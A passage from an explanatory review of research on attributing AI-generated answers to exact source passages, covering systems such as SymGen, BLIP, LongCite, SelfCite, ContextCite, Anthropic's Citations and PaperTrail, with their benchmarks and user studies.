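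Finding the exact passage remains much harder than finding the right document, at least for small models. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) had two open-weight models follow each claim with a document's name and a word-for-word quotation from it. On questions written by experts in 32 fields, Qwen3-8B had an F1 score of 56 out of 100 for choosing documents but only 6 for the quotations.

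Some of that gap came from inexact copying. The researchers added a program that replaced each inexact quotation with the most similar text in the cited document, and the score for quotations rose from 6 to 28. On another set of questions based on Wikipedia, it rose from 13 to 62. But on biomedical questions, the same repair lowered the score of the other model, Gemma 3 12B, from 29 to 21. LAQuer already corrects GPT-4o's copying errors in a similar way, so its remaining failures are more likely to come from choosing the wrong text to quote.

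A model's internal signals may also be more useful than the hidden-state results suggested. *MultAttnAttrib* (2026), by researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Adobe, uses attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. A model has many attention heads, each with its own weights, and some concentrate their weight on the passage that contains the answer.

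To identify those heads, the researchers ran 90 questions with known evidence twice each, the second time replacing the evidence with material from another document. They kept the heads whose attention to that position dropped the most. For a new answer, the system averages the attention of these heads over the document, scores each image and stretch of text, and returns those above a threshold.

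On 608 test questions about long documents with text and images, this method clearly outperformed prompting the same model and matched a prompted GPT-5.4. It took 2.2 seconds per answer, compared with 15.7 for prompting, a difference that a reader who has just selected a phrase would notice.

The test was more favorable than LAQuer's in one respect, because a model had written the questions from chosen passages or images, so the right evidence was known and usually compact. The score measured overlap with that evidence, so a span could score well and still leave out the subject.

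*MultAttnAttrib* also cannot report that evidence is missing. If nothing scores above the threshold, it returns the highest-scoring passage or image anyway, so a reader who asks about an unsupported claim will still see something highlighted.

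## SymGen and BLIP: tracing values and answers to the data behind them

LAQuer searches for a source after the model has written its answer, and the text it returns is often not enough to support the claim. SymGen and BLIP instead rely on steps a program can carry out or test. With SymGen, the model writes a reference to a data field where a number or name should go, and a program fills in the value. BLIP looks for a short excerpt from a document and tests whether the model gives the same answer from the excerpt alone.

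### How SymGen fills in a value

*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) presents SymGen, a method for generating text from structured data, such as match statistics or company accounts. Every value in the data has a label, and SymGen prompts the model to write that label in double curly brackets instead of copying the value.

In one record, the Atlanta Hawks beat the Orlando Magic 95–88 in a basketball game. GPT-4 wrote that a strong third quarter, in which the Hawks scored `home_line.pts_qtr3` points, helped them win. The program replaced the label with 34. When a reader hovers over a number, the interface describes the field and highlights its cell in the table.

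| Part of the sentence | Where it comes from | What the reader still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| "34" | The field for the Hawks' third-quarter points | Whether this is the right field |
| "third quarter" and "points" | The model's own words | Whether they match the field's description |
| "strong performance" and "helped them secure the victory" | The model's own words | Other fields, which show that the Hawks trailed 42–45 at half-time and won the third quarter 34–22 |

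The guarantee covers only the copying of values in the first row. According to MIT EECS's *Making it easier to verify an AI model’s responses*, the displayed value is a verbatim copy, but the model could reference the wrong field and the person checking might not notice. In one summary, the model gave a team's second-quarter points as its half-time score instead of adding the first two quarters. In another, it added 1 to the winner's number of wins, which already included that game.

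The words around a value can also be wrong. In an ordinary summary of the Hawks game, generated without references for comparison, GPT-4 wrote that the Hawks scored 28 points in the first quarter and "maintained their lead throughout the game", although they were behind at half-time. A reference for the 28 would have helped a reader confirm that number but not detect the false claim about the lead.

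Torroba Hennigen and colleagues report that 99.5% to 99.8% of references were correct. At those rates, a summary with 27 references, like the Hawks one, would contain at least one wrong reference about 5% to 13% of the time, if the errors are independent.

The model can write the references directly, or it can write ordinary text first and then replace the values with references. In the second case, the reference doesn't record where the model got the number. Two Hawks players, Al Horford and Jeff Teague, each scored 17 points, so a reference to the wrong player's field would still display the right number.

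References may also stop a model from substituting memorized facts for the data. The researchers altered facts in the records of famous scientists, had GPT-3.5 write obituaries from them, and asked a model questions about the obituaries. When that model gave an answer, the answer matched the altered record 84.1% of the time for obituaries with references and 80.4% for those without. The difference almost disappeared when the prompt included two worked examples.

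Writing references in place of figures can make reasoning harder for a model. On 32 questions about company finances, GPT-3.5's share of acceptable answers fell from 94% to 66% when it had to write references without being shown worked examples. It sometimes referred to all the right figures but named the wrong one as the largest, probably because the figures never appeared in its text. GPT-4 did about as well with or without references.

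### Faster verdicts, but no more errors caught

To test whether the links help people, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues took five correct game summaries and made three faulty versions of each, swapping one reference per version for another whose value differed by at most 2. They recruited 60 people online and showed each person four summaries beside the data table, two with links and two without. Each summary had a 50% chance of containing an error. Participants decided whether each summary agreed with the table and earned a reward for each correct verdict.

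| | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per summary | 2.50 | 1.98 |
| Confidence in the verdict (out of 5) | 4.44 | 4.63 |
| Ease of reaching it (out of 5) | 3.63 | 4.14 |

People decided about 20% faster with links, which would let someone check about 30 summaries an hour instead of 24. They also rated the task 14% easier. The paper reports a 5% rise in confidence, though these averages work out to 4%. Participants were equally likely to identify errors with and without links.

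The time saved is smaller than the 41% to 53% that Slobodkin and colleagues measured for text highlights. A table already has labels for its rows and columns, so finding a number in it is easier than finding a fact in an article. The participants also had to check every value, since any could have been the wrong one.

The links did not help people find errors, which is surprising because they expose errors of this kind. In a practice example, the text gave Stephen Curry 38 points instead of 37. Moving the cursor over the 38 showed that it was his team's three-point shooting percentage. Some participants may have seen that the number had a source and not read the description closely. The sample was also small. Each condition had about 120 verdicts, and only about half of the summaries contained an error, so a difference of ten percentage points in the share of errors caught could easily have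 gone undetected.

Higher confidence without higher accuracy can be harmful if people use their confidence to decide when to stop checking. The increase here was small, and it would be an improvement if people had previously doubted correct verdicts. But the averages combine right and wrong verdicts, so we can't tell from them whether people became more certain of their mistakes. In real use, errors would also be much rarer than the experiment's one in every two summaries, which could make people less careful.

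### How BLIP finds an excerpt

SymGen needs a table or similar record, which most documents are not. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, describe a method for ordinary text that works with any model without changing how it writes. They work with journalists who are building a database of police use of force in California from more than 3,500 cases and 1.5 million pages. In one case, a model had to use a 35-page file to name the officers involved in an incident. The journalists often read the whole file to check such an answer.

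BLIP looks for what database researchers call provenance, the part of the data that an answer came from. Lin and colleagues call an excerpt "verifiable" if

*L*(*P*, *Q*) ≡ *L*(*T*, *Q*)

Here *T* is the full text, *Q* the question, and *P* a selection of sentences from *T* in their original order. *L*(*T*, *Q*) is the answer model *L* gives from the full text, and ≡ means two answers are equivalent. If the wording differs, a language model checks whether they mean the same thing, as "2012" and "year 2012" do. In a separate test, models made such judgments correctly about 94% of the time.

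An excerpt is "minimal" if removing any single sentence from it changes the answer, but it isn't always the smallest possible excerpt. Suppose a document has four sentences, and the model answers correctly when given the whole document, the first three sentences, or the first sentence alone, but not when given any other selection. BLIP would stop at three sentences, because removing any one of them changes the answer. This problem seems to be rare. For 96% to 100% of the questions tested, the researchers could add sentences to the minimal excerpt one at a time until they reached the full document, without the answer ever changing.

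Trying every combination of sentences would take far too long, and even removing one sentence at a time from a full scientific paper took more than two hours. BLIP therefore works in two phases:

1. **Pruning.** It divides the document into 20 blocks and ranks them by how closely they relate to the question and answer. It gives the model the top block, then the top two, and so on until the answer matches. If about eight blocks are not enough, it switches to a binary search, which halves the range of possible sizes with each test.
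2. **Refinement.** It removes sentences from the remaining text, starting at the end. If the answer stays the same, it tries to remove two more, then four, then eight. If the answer changes, it puts the last batch back and tries a single sentence. It repeats the process until it can't remove anything else.

Starting at the end saves money because the beginning of the text stays the same from one test to the next, and model providers charge less for input that repeats the start of an earlier request.

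The first phase requires little reading when the ranking is good. If the answer appears after *k* blocks, the model has read 1 + 2 + … + *k* = *k*(*k* + 1)/2 blocks in total. For *k* = 3, that is 6 blocks, or 30% as much as reading all 20 once. If the model needed all 20, it would read 210 blocks, more than ten times the document, so BLIP changes its method partway.

The table gives the results for the version Lin and colleagues recommend, with GPT-4o mini as the model. The cost and time cover finding the excerpt but not answering the question. The time also excludes the ranking calculations, which can run in advance.

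| Documents | Average length in tokens | Share left in the excerpt | Search cost, compared with answering | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 8,972 | 3.3% | 1.3 times | 8.0 |
| Wikipedia pages (Natural Questions) | 7,957 | 4.6% | 1.1 times | 8.3 |
| Wikipedia passages (HotpotQA) | 1,233 | 7.9% | 1.1 times | 4.0 |
| Legal contracts | 9,964 | 2.8% | 1.4 times | 9.8 |
| Medical research | 891 | 11.3% | 1.2 times | 4.2 |

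An answer with an excerpt therefore costs a little over twice as much as an answer alone. For a scientific paper, the reader has about 220 words to read instead of 6,700, which takes roughly one minute instead of 28.

BLIP's excerpts reproduced the answer every time, because BLIP keeps only excerpts that do. Sentences that models listed as their own evidence reproduced it 53% to 74% of the time on average, depending on the model. A more informative test used 200 questions about large tables, where the researchers knew which rows contained the evidence. BLIP's excerpts always included those rows, and included nothing else in 96% to 100% of cases. When asked to list its evidence, GPT-4o found exactly the right rows in 62% to 79% of cases.

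### What eight readers thought of the excerpts

Lin and colleagues also asked eight people to judge answers about four documents: a police report, a legal document, a scientific paper and a financial report. For each document, the participants saw one answer with a BLIP excerpt, one with passages from an ordinary relevance search, and one with no evidence.

The eight participants rated the usefulness of BLIP's excerpts at 4.75 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.1 for the search passages. They judged that BLIP's excerpts had no missing or extra information 82% of the time, compared with 21% for the search passages. BLIP's share ranged from 63% for the financial report to 100% for the legal document. With eight people each judging four documents, the 82% is only about 26 of 32 judgments.

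Some excerpts contained more than a person needed. Readers knew that "we employed 29,239 people" referred to Amazon, but the model needed another sentence with the company's name. A similar sentence would have helped in LAQuer's results, which often left out who or what a passage was about. Other excerpts contained too little. One listed a reporting officer under "use of force details" without making clear whether that officer had used force.

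Participants found long excerpts hard to interpret even when every sentence was necessary. One participant wanted the system to highlight sentences within an excerpt and show which part of the answer each supported. Lin and colleagues also suggest letting readers shorten or expand an excerpt. When given no evidence or too little, participants often resorted to keyword searches. They typically ran about two searches and skimmed 18 matches to find the relevant text.

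The study reports ratings, but not how long people took to check answers or how often they recognized a wrong one. Its separate figure for "human review effort", 3% to 12% of the document for BLIP, is calculated on the assumption that if the model can reproduce its answer from part of the document, a reader needs only that part.

### When the same answer is good evidence

If the model reproduces an answer from an excerpt alone, the excerpt was enough to produce it. The model may still have relied on a different passage when it read the full document, since an officer's name may appear in several places. Deleting a passage from the full input tests more directly whether the model relied on it.

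The police files suit BLIP well because the answer is a specific name that the model is unlikely to have learned in training. If the model gives the same name when given only two sentences, those sentences probably contain the evidence. But if the answer is a famous fact, the model may give it from memory whatever excerpt it receives. Asking the question without any document would reveal this.

The test is also weak for yes-or-no questions, which made up 71% of the questions about contracts. Suppose the model correctly answers "no" when asked if a contract has a non-compete clause. Almost any sentence from the contract would produce the same answer, and none would show that the clause is missing. Lin and colleagues warn that their excerpts become less useful for questions involving negation or calculations such as averages. For example, the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, so an excerpt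 containing only the number 3 would pass the test.

Even a specific answer can come from the wrong passage. For example, a model asked when a paper was published could take the right year from an entry in the paper's reference list for a different paper published that year. BLIP can therefore return several excerpts and let the reader decide which ones support the answer. Looking for up to five excerpts raises the cost of the search from about 1.3 to 1.8 times the cost of answering.

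If the model has misread the document, it will usually misread the excerpt in the same way. In a hypothetical example from MIT's *Citation tool offers a new approach to trustworthy AI-generated content*, an assistant finds an article that says GPT-4, an older model, has 1 trillion parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), and reports that figure for GPT-4o. The article's sentence would probably lead the assistant to repeat the mistake, so the sentence would pass BLIP's test. A careful reader could still catch the error, because the excerpt names GPT-4 rather than GPT-4o.

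A misreading is harder to catch when the model has overlooked something elsewhere in the document. Suppose one clause of a contract allows refunds within 30 days, and another, ten pages later, excludes custom orders. A customer asks about a custom order, and the model misses the exclusion and answers that a refund is possible. BLIP would remove the exclusion because the answer stays the same without it, leaving the reader with only the clause that seems to support the answer.

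BLIP therefore tends to leave out the qualifications that the model ignored. A second model answering from the excerpt would also miss the exclusion, because the excerpt omits it. The second model would have to read the whole contract, and if the two answers then disagreed, the reader would know to look beyond the excerpt.

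## LongCite, SelfCite and Anthropic's Citations: sentence-level citations in long documents

BLIP has to run the model many times to find an excerpt for one answer. Having the model cite its evidence as it writes takes less computation. If a program numbers every sentence of a document, the model can follow each statement with the numbers of the sentences that support it, such as 302–303, and an interface can highlight those sentences. The model can still write the wrong numbers, so researchers have looked for ways to train it to cite correctly and to test its citations.

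### Quotations copied word for word

GopherCite, an early system, quoted its evidence instead of citing it by number. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model to answer a question and then copy a supporting passage from a page found through Google Search. While the model writes the quotation, a program allows only words that continue an exact passage from the page, so the model can't alter or invent quotations. Without this restriction, about 75% of its quotations were exact.

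The system generated up to 64 answers per question, and a second model, trained on people's preferences, chose the best. People judged the chosen answer both plausible and supported for 80% of short factual questions and 67% of questions that needed an explanation. When the system declined to answer the 30% of questions whose answers scored lowest, these figures rose to about 90% and 80%.

An exact quotation can still support a false claim. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers, raters found 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22% truthful and informative. Menick and colleagues point out that the quotation format encourages such mistakes. A page with the slogan is easy to find, but if no page states that Red Bull doesn't make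 people grow wings, the model has nothing to quote in support of a true answer. They also warn that a quotation can be cherry-picked, for example from a study that other researchers failed to replicate.

### Building training data from coarse to fine

*LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) cites sentences for every statement in a long answer, using documents of up to 128,000 tokens, whereas GopherCite gave one quotation per answer. The researchers first tried giving existing models instructions and one example. GPT-4o's correctness score fell from 78.2 to 69.4 when it had to cite, and each passage it cited was about six sentences long.

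They therefore decided to train smaller models, which required thousands of long documents with well-cited answers. They had another model, GLM-4, produce these in four steps:

1. GLM-4 reads a document and writes a question and an answer. It adds no citations yet, because citing at this stage could make the answer worse.
2. A search program uses each sentence of the answer to find related chunks of the document, each 128 tokens long. GLM-4 divides the answer into statements and cites the chunks that support each one.
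3. Chunks often begin or end in the middle of a sentence, so a program adds the neighboring chunks and numbers the complete sentences. GLM-4 then picks the sentences that support the statement, or reports that there are none.
4. A program discards the example if fewer than 20% of the statements have citations, since such an answer may have come from GLM-4's training instead of the document.

This produced 44,600 examples from 50,000 documents. Zhang and colleagues used them to train two open-weight models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Learning to cite also improved the answers. The smaller model scored 71.7 for correctness, compared with 67.6 for a version trained on the same questions and answers without citations. The researchers also compared answers from the larger model and its counterpart trained without citations. The counterpart relied too much on the beginning of the document,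 while the citing model used the whole document more evenly.

### Testing a citation by removing it

LongCite's models learned from GLM-4's choice of sentences, including any mistakes in it. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) improves citations without labels from people or a stronger model. It edits the document and measures how this changes the probability that the model assigns to a statement it has already written.

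Let *r* be the statement, *C* the full document, *E* the cited sentences, and *C* \ *E* the document without them. SelfCite calculates two numbers:

drop = log *p*(*r* | *C*) − log *p*(*r* | *C* \ *E*)

hold = log *p*(*r* | *E*) − log *p*(*r* | *C*)

A large drop means that the statement becomes much less likely without the cited sentences, so they were necessary. A hold near zero or above means that the cited sentences alone make the statement about as likely as the full document does, so they were sufficient. BLIP's test, which tries to reproduce an answer from an excerpt, resembles the second measure. When SelfCite adds the two, the term for the full document cancels out:

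reward = log *p*(*r* | *E*) − log *p*(*r* | *C* \ *E*)

In an invented example, a statement combines facts from two sentences and has a probability of 40% given the full document. The table compares four possible citations, using natural logarithms.

| What the model cites | Probability with only the cited text | Probability without the cited text | Drop | Hold | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
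| Both sentences | 32% | 5% | 2.08 | −0.22 | 1.86 |
| One of the two | 8% | 10% | 1.39 | −1.61 | −0.22 |
| Both, plus an irrelevant sentence | 30% | 5% | 2.08 | −0.29 | 1.79 |
| The whole document | 40% | 4% | 2.30 | 0.00 | 2.30 |

The reward is clearly higher for the complete citation than for the incomplete one, but including the irrelevant sentence hardly lowers it. Citing the whole document gives the highest reward but would be useless to a reader, so Chuang and colleagues exclude any citation longer than 384 tokens, unless it is a single sentence.

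SelfCite uses the reward in two ways. The simpler one is to generate ten candidate citations for each statement and keep the one with the highest reward. In a summary of a government report on privacy law, one statement drew on sentences 302, 303 and 306. The model's original citation left out 302 and included 305, which was irrelevant. The correct citation was kept because its reward was 0.578, compared with 0.547 for the original.

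This method is slow because the model has to process two edited versions of the document for every candidate, so the researchers also trained the model on pairs of answers with the same text but different citations, teaching it to prefer the citations with the higher reward. The higher-reward citations tended to be slightly longer, and at first the model learned to cite more, which lowered its citation score on one dataset from 64.1 to 60.5. When the researchers added random nearby sentences to the rejected citations to make the lengths equal, the score rose to 71.5 instead.

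Across all the datasets, choosing among candidates raised the score of LongCite's 8-billion-parameter model from 73.8 to 77.5, training alone raised it to 77.9, and combining the two raised it to 79.1. Training alone therefore brings most of the improvement without slowing down each answer.

### Removing sentences at random

SelfCite can only choose among citations that the model proposes. ContextCite scores every sentence in the document, so it also works with models that give no citations. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove a random selection of sentences, measure the probability of the original statement, and repeat this with other selections. They then fit a simple formula to the results:

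log(*f* / (1 − *f*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

*f* is the probability of the statement, and *vᵢ* is 1 if sentence *i* stayed in the document and 0 if it was removed. The weight *wᵢ* is the sentence's score, and *b* is a constant. The left side is the log-odds, which can take any value, whereas a probability must be between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose *b* is −4, two sentences have a weight of 3 each, and the others have a weight of 0. The statement then has a probability of about 2% without either sentence, 27% with one, and 88% with both.

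In one of the paper's examples, an answer about the weather in Antarctica, the method needed only 32 rounds of removal for a document of 98 sentences. Normally 32 measurements can't determine 98 weights, but they were enough here because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and the fitting method (LASSO) sets most weights to zero. The formula is less suitable when two sentences state the same fact, because removing one makes little difference as long as the other remains.

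ContextCite can also score sentences for a single phrase of the answer, as LAQuer does, and it can expose tampering. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in a document to manipulate the answer, ContextCite ranked the hidden text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

### Text that supports a statement and text the model used

Removing sentences shows which text the model used, but that text doesn't always support the statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call finding the text the model used "contributive" attribution, and finding text that supports the statement "corroborative" attribution. The table shows how the two can differ. The Berlin examples are adapted from Wallat and colleagues, and the GPT-4 example is the misreading described in the section on BLIP.

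| | The text supports the statement | The text does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| **The model used the text** | It reads "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and answers "Berlin" | It reads a figure for GPT-4 and reports it for GPT-4o |
| **The model did not use the text** | It answers "Berlin" from its training, then cites the same sentence | It answers "Berlin" from its training, then cites a page about Berlin's nightlife |

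A reader checking a fact needs text that supports it, whether or not the model used that text, while someone who wants to know why the model made a mistake needs the text it used. In the GPT-4o example, no sentence supports the claim, but ContextCite could identify the sentence the model misread.

Wallat and colleagues argue that in fields such as law and medicine, readers need assurance that the model relied on the cited source, as well as that the source supports the claim. Documents in these fields are complex, and readers may find it hard to judge support for themselves. But a model can misread a source it relied on, so checking support is still necessary.

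In practice, the text that supports a claim is often the text the model used to write it. SelfCite's reward measures only what the model used, yet it improved scores for how well citations support claims. Like BLIP's test, the reward is less helpful when the model can produce the fact without the source, because good and bad citations would then receive similar rewards.

A model can also cite a source because of a superficial match in wording. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, five passages and asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about the actor. They then pasted four words of its answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

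The citation moved this way for 14%, 15% and 9% of cited statements on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. These citations wouldn't help a reader check the answer either, because the cartoon summary doesn't support it. Real pages rarely contain words copied from the answer, so the percentages don't show how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

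Khan and Bhuyan ran the same test on three versions of the model that other researchers had trained with rewards for correct final answers. Overall, these versions were no better at resisting the pasted words. The test could have missed a change of a few percentage points, but a large improvement is unlikely. Rewarding correct answers apparently doesn't teach a model to cite well, which is a reason to reward the citations themselves, as SelfCite does.

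In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for the cause inside a model. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer simple questions with either a relevant or an irrelevant document, then swapped parts of its internal calculations between the two runs. Whether the model added a citation depended heavily on whether the document and the question named the same thing, such as Uganda, and less on the model's internal representation of the answer. Larger models may work differently.

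### What Anthropic's Citations feature guarantees

Anthropic launched Citations in January 2025 for developers who build products with its Claude models. The developer supplies the documents, and Claude's answer comes back in pieces, each with pointers to the passages cited for it. The current documentation, Anthropic's *Citations*, describes three kinds of document:

| Document | How it is divided | Position given in the pointer |
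|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Into sentences | First and last character |
| PDF | Into sentences | Page numbers |
| Custom content | Into blocks chosen by the developer | Block numbers |

Suppose the document is "The grass is green. The sky is blue." When Claude answers that the grass is green, the pointer contains the first sentence, the document's number and title, and the positions 0 and 20, which mark where the sentence starts and ends. A product can use the positions to highlight the sentence, but the developer has to build the highlighting. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic's new Citations API*, noted that the feature needs "quite a bit of assembly" to be useful.

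Claude produces a citation in a fixed format, and Anthropic's software converts it into the quoted text and its position, so Claude doesn't write out the quotation itself. Anthropic states in a guide for developers that the feature will not return pointers to documents or locations that the developer did not provide. The quoted text therefore exists where the pointer indicates. Google's text-fragment links don't guarantee this, because they depend on the page staying unchanged.

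The fixed format of Anthropic's citations doesn't guarantee that the quoted text supports the claim, or that Claude used it to write the response. Anthropic has described the citations in both ways. *Introducing Citations on the Anthropic API* (2025) calls them the passages Claude "uses to generate responses", while the current documentation calls them passages that "support each claim".

The feature has other limits that affect readers:

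- A claim may have no citation. Anthropic advises developers who extract data from documents to check that every value has one. If the prompt asks only for structured data, the answer may contain few citations or none.
- Claude can't cite images or scanned pages without extractable text.
- Claude can read a document's title but can't cite it. If only the title names the company that a report is about, the highlighted sentence won't show which company it means.
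- For a PDF, the pointer gives only the page, so a product that highlights the sentence has to find the quoted text on that page.

Anthropic's evidence that the feature works well comes mainly from its own tests and customers. Anthropic reported recall up to 15% higher than with most systems that developers had built themselves. One customer, the financial software company Endex, said invented sources and formatting problems had fallen from 10% to zero. A fixed format should prevent such errors, but the figure doesn't measure how often the cited passages supported the claims.

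### How the systems compare

Chuang and colleagues tested the feature independently, using the version of Claude available in January 2025. They used LongBench-Cite, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues created for LongCite, with questions about long documents in English and Chinese. GPT-4o judges the citations. For recall, a statement receives 1 if its cited passages together fully support it, 0.5 if they partly support it, and 0 if they don't. Precision is the share of cited passages that support at least part of the statement. The two are combined for each answer as

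F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table averages the results over the benchmark's five groups of questions.

| System | Recall | Precision | F1 | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given instructions and an example | 64.1 | 73.7 | 65.6 | 220 |
| ContextCite, with 256 rounds of removal | 63.9 | 83.3 | 68.9 | 101 |
| LongCite-8B | 70.3 | 84.6 | 73.8 | 84 |
| SelfCite, with training and a choice of candidates | 76.1 | 88.1 | 79.1 | 95 |
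| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Citations | 73.6 | 94.6 | 81.3 | 89 |

Almost every passage that Claude cited was relevant, but the passages often didn't cover the whole statement, so a reader would sometimes have needed to look elsewhere for the rest of the evidence. SelfCite had slightly better recall with a much smaller model.

GPT-4o judges these citations more strictly than people do. On one group of questions, it gave LongCite-8B an F1 of 67.4, compared with 82.6 from people. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to cited sentences with unclear pronouns, such as "he" or "our method".

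The size of the cited units can also change which model seems best. On the English part of LongBench-Cite, Wang and colleagues compared statements that cited 16 to 31 sentences. When models had to cite in units of two sentences, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.54 and the 70-billion-parameter one scored 0.40. With units of four sentences, the larger model scored higher. A benchmark that requires very small units may therefore underrate the models that are best at combining evidence.

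Other recent scores measure something easier than finding the right sentences. *GenProve* (2026) presents a model trained to cite individual sentences, but the model's F1 of 92.4 is for choosing the right documents. Training rewarded both good citations and answers close to a reference answer. Without the answer reward, citations improved but answers got worse. *ResearchQA* (2026), a benchmark on scientific papers, measures "citation accuracy" by whether the cited words appear in the source. Anthropic's feature should do well on this test by design, even when the cited words don't support the claim.

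None of these scores shows whether the model overlooked conflicting evidence elsewhere, as in the summary of the drug recall. Yeginbergen and colleagues gave models five documents for each biomedical question, and 82% of the time the models cited only the first two.

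## PaperTrail: whether readers act on more detailed evidence

Citation benchmarks measure whether a system points to the right sentences, but a reader still has to look at those sentences and act on them. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested whether more detailed evidence leads people to act. They built a tool that compares an AI's answer with scientific papers claim by claim, gave it to researchers at NASA, and measured how much of an AI-written draft the researchers changed. The researchers trusted the AI less with this tool than with a simpler interface, but they edited its draft no more.

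### Matching claims in both directions

PaperTrail answers questions about a fixed set of papers:

1. Before anyone asks a question, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro goes through each paper a paragraph at a time and lists its atomic claims. A program then finds the sentences in the paper that are closest in meaning to each claim and stores them as evidence.
2. When someone asks a question, a Gemini model answers it with the papers in its input. Gemini 2.5 Pro then splits the answer into claims and the evidence given for them.
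3. The system selects the papers' claims that are relevant to the question, and the model pairs them with claims in the answer that mean the same thing.
4. A program compares the evidence in the answer with the evidence from the papers. If the two are not similar enough, it flags the evidence in the answer as possibly unsupported.

The answer appears in the middle of the screen. When the reader clicks a claim, the rest of the answer turns gray and a panel highlights the matching claim from a paper, with its evidence. Teal cards show matched claims, and red cards show relevant claims that the answer left out. A bar shows how many of the relevant claims the answer included.

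PaperTrail is unusual in listing omissions. In the refund example, it could use a red card to show the clause about custom orders, which BLIP would drop.

But a red card doesn't always mean something is wrong, because any short answer leaves out most of what several papers contain. PaperTrail can also miss claims. In tests, its extraction method recovered 62% of the reference claims in one dataset and 88% in another. If it misses a claim, an answer that states that claim correctly may appear to lack support. Martin-Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that users can't easily tell such a gap from a real error.

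### Lower trust, but no more editing

The 26 participants were scientists and engineers who did not know the four papers on Mars exploration used in the study. Each completed two tasks, with a suggested time of about 20 minutes each. In one, they edited an AI draft of about 300 words that compared the papers. In the other, they edited a draft that defended one of the papers against critics, as if they had written the paper themselves. They could ask a chatbot about the papers while they worked. Each person used PaperTrail for one task and the simpler interface for the other, and the researchers varied which interface came first.

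The simpler interface already had localized attribution. It highlighted sentences in the chatbot's answers, and clicking one displayed the source passage word for word. The experiment therefore compared two kinds of localized evidence and can't show how either compares with links to whole papers.

| Average | Source passages on a click | PaperTrail | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | .015 |
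| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | .026 |
| Reliance, or how little of the draft people changed (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | .31 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | .53 |
| Clicks | 8.3 | 12.5 | .14 |

The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the interface had no effect. At the usual threshold of .05, only the differences in trust and usability are statistically significant.

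Lower trust is an improvement only if people had trusted the model too much, and the study did not establish how much trust the model's answers deserved. Seeing a panel of red cards might also lower people's trust in an excellent answer.

With the simpler interface, people who trusted the model more tended to change less of its draft (a correlation of 0.57). With PaperTrail, that relationship almost disappeared (0.06). Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the tool may have separated people's general trust in AI from their reliance on the text. With only 26 people, though, a gap this large is near the limit of what chance could produce.

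More than half of the participants mentioned a lack of time. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." PaperTrail took about 90 seconds on average to respond to a question, mainly because it had to split and match the claims. Four questions would have meant six minutes of waiting in a 20-minute task, although suggested questions had stored answers that appeared immediately. Another participant found the screen cluttered on a small laptop. The researchers also suggest that people may have left the draft alone because they expected PaperTrail to alert them to any problem.

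### What the amount of editing can't show

Martin-Boyle and colleagues calculated reliance as

reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced) / (words in the longer version)

The researchers ignored common words such as "the" and treated different forms of a word as the same. A score of 1 means that the person made no changes that affected the score.

One of the Mars papers proposes a settlement for 36 people. Suppose a draft with 150 countable words gives the number as 50. An editor who corrects it changes one word and scores 0.99. Another editor misses the error but replaces 20 words to improve the style and scores 0.87, so the editor who found the mistake is counted as relying more on the AI.

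The averages of 0.73 and 0.75 mean that people changed roughly a quarter of the text with either interface. The researchers did not assess whether the edits removed unsupported claims or added missing ones, so PaperTrail could have led to better edits of the same length. The scores also varied widely between people, and a study with this sample size could easily have missed a difference of about 0.1.

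The researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who completed the study, making these decisions without looking at the main results. Some had rushed through without using the tools, some had typed gibberish, and others said delays had kept them from engaging with the information. People who rush and ignore the evidence are common in ordinary use, so the remaining 26 were probably more willing to check than most, yet they still did not edit more when given more detailed evidence.

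### How often people look at sources

Most people don't open the cited sources, so they don't get to the point of deciding what to do with the evidence. In the browsing data on AI Overviews, people clicked a cited source in 1% of visits. Rates are higher in laboratory studies, partly because participants have a task to complete, but opening a source is still uncommon.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 undergraduates use nine AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. The researchers asked the students to judge whether the answers were accurate but did not mention the references. Hover and click rates for references stayed below 25% for every system and were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12% respectively. The students often accepted an answer without looking at its references, and their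 satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few to rank the systems, but the rates were notably low for a task about accuracy.

*Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) reports a larger experiment that varied how sources appear. In it, 372 people wrote short essays on policy questions, such as whether the United States should provide universal health care, with help from a chatbot that cited web pages. All four versions of the interface had a card for each source showing its title, website and a snippet of text. The table combines hovers over the cards and over the citation numbers in the text.

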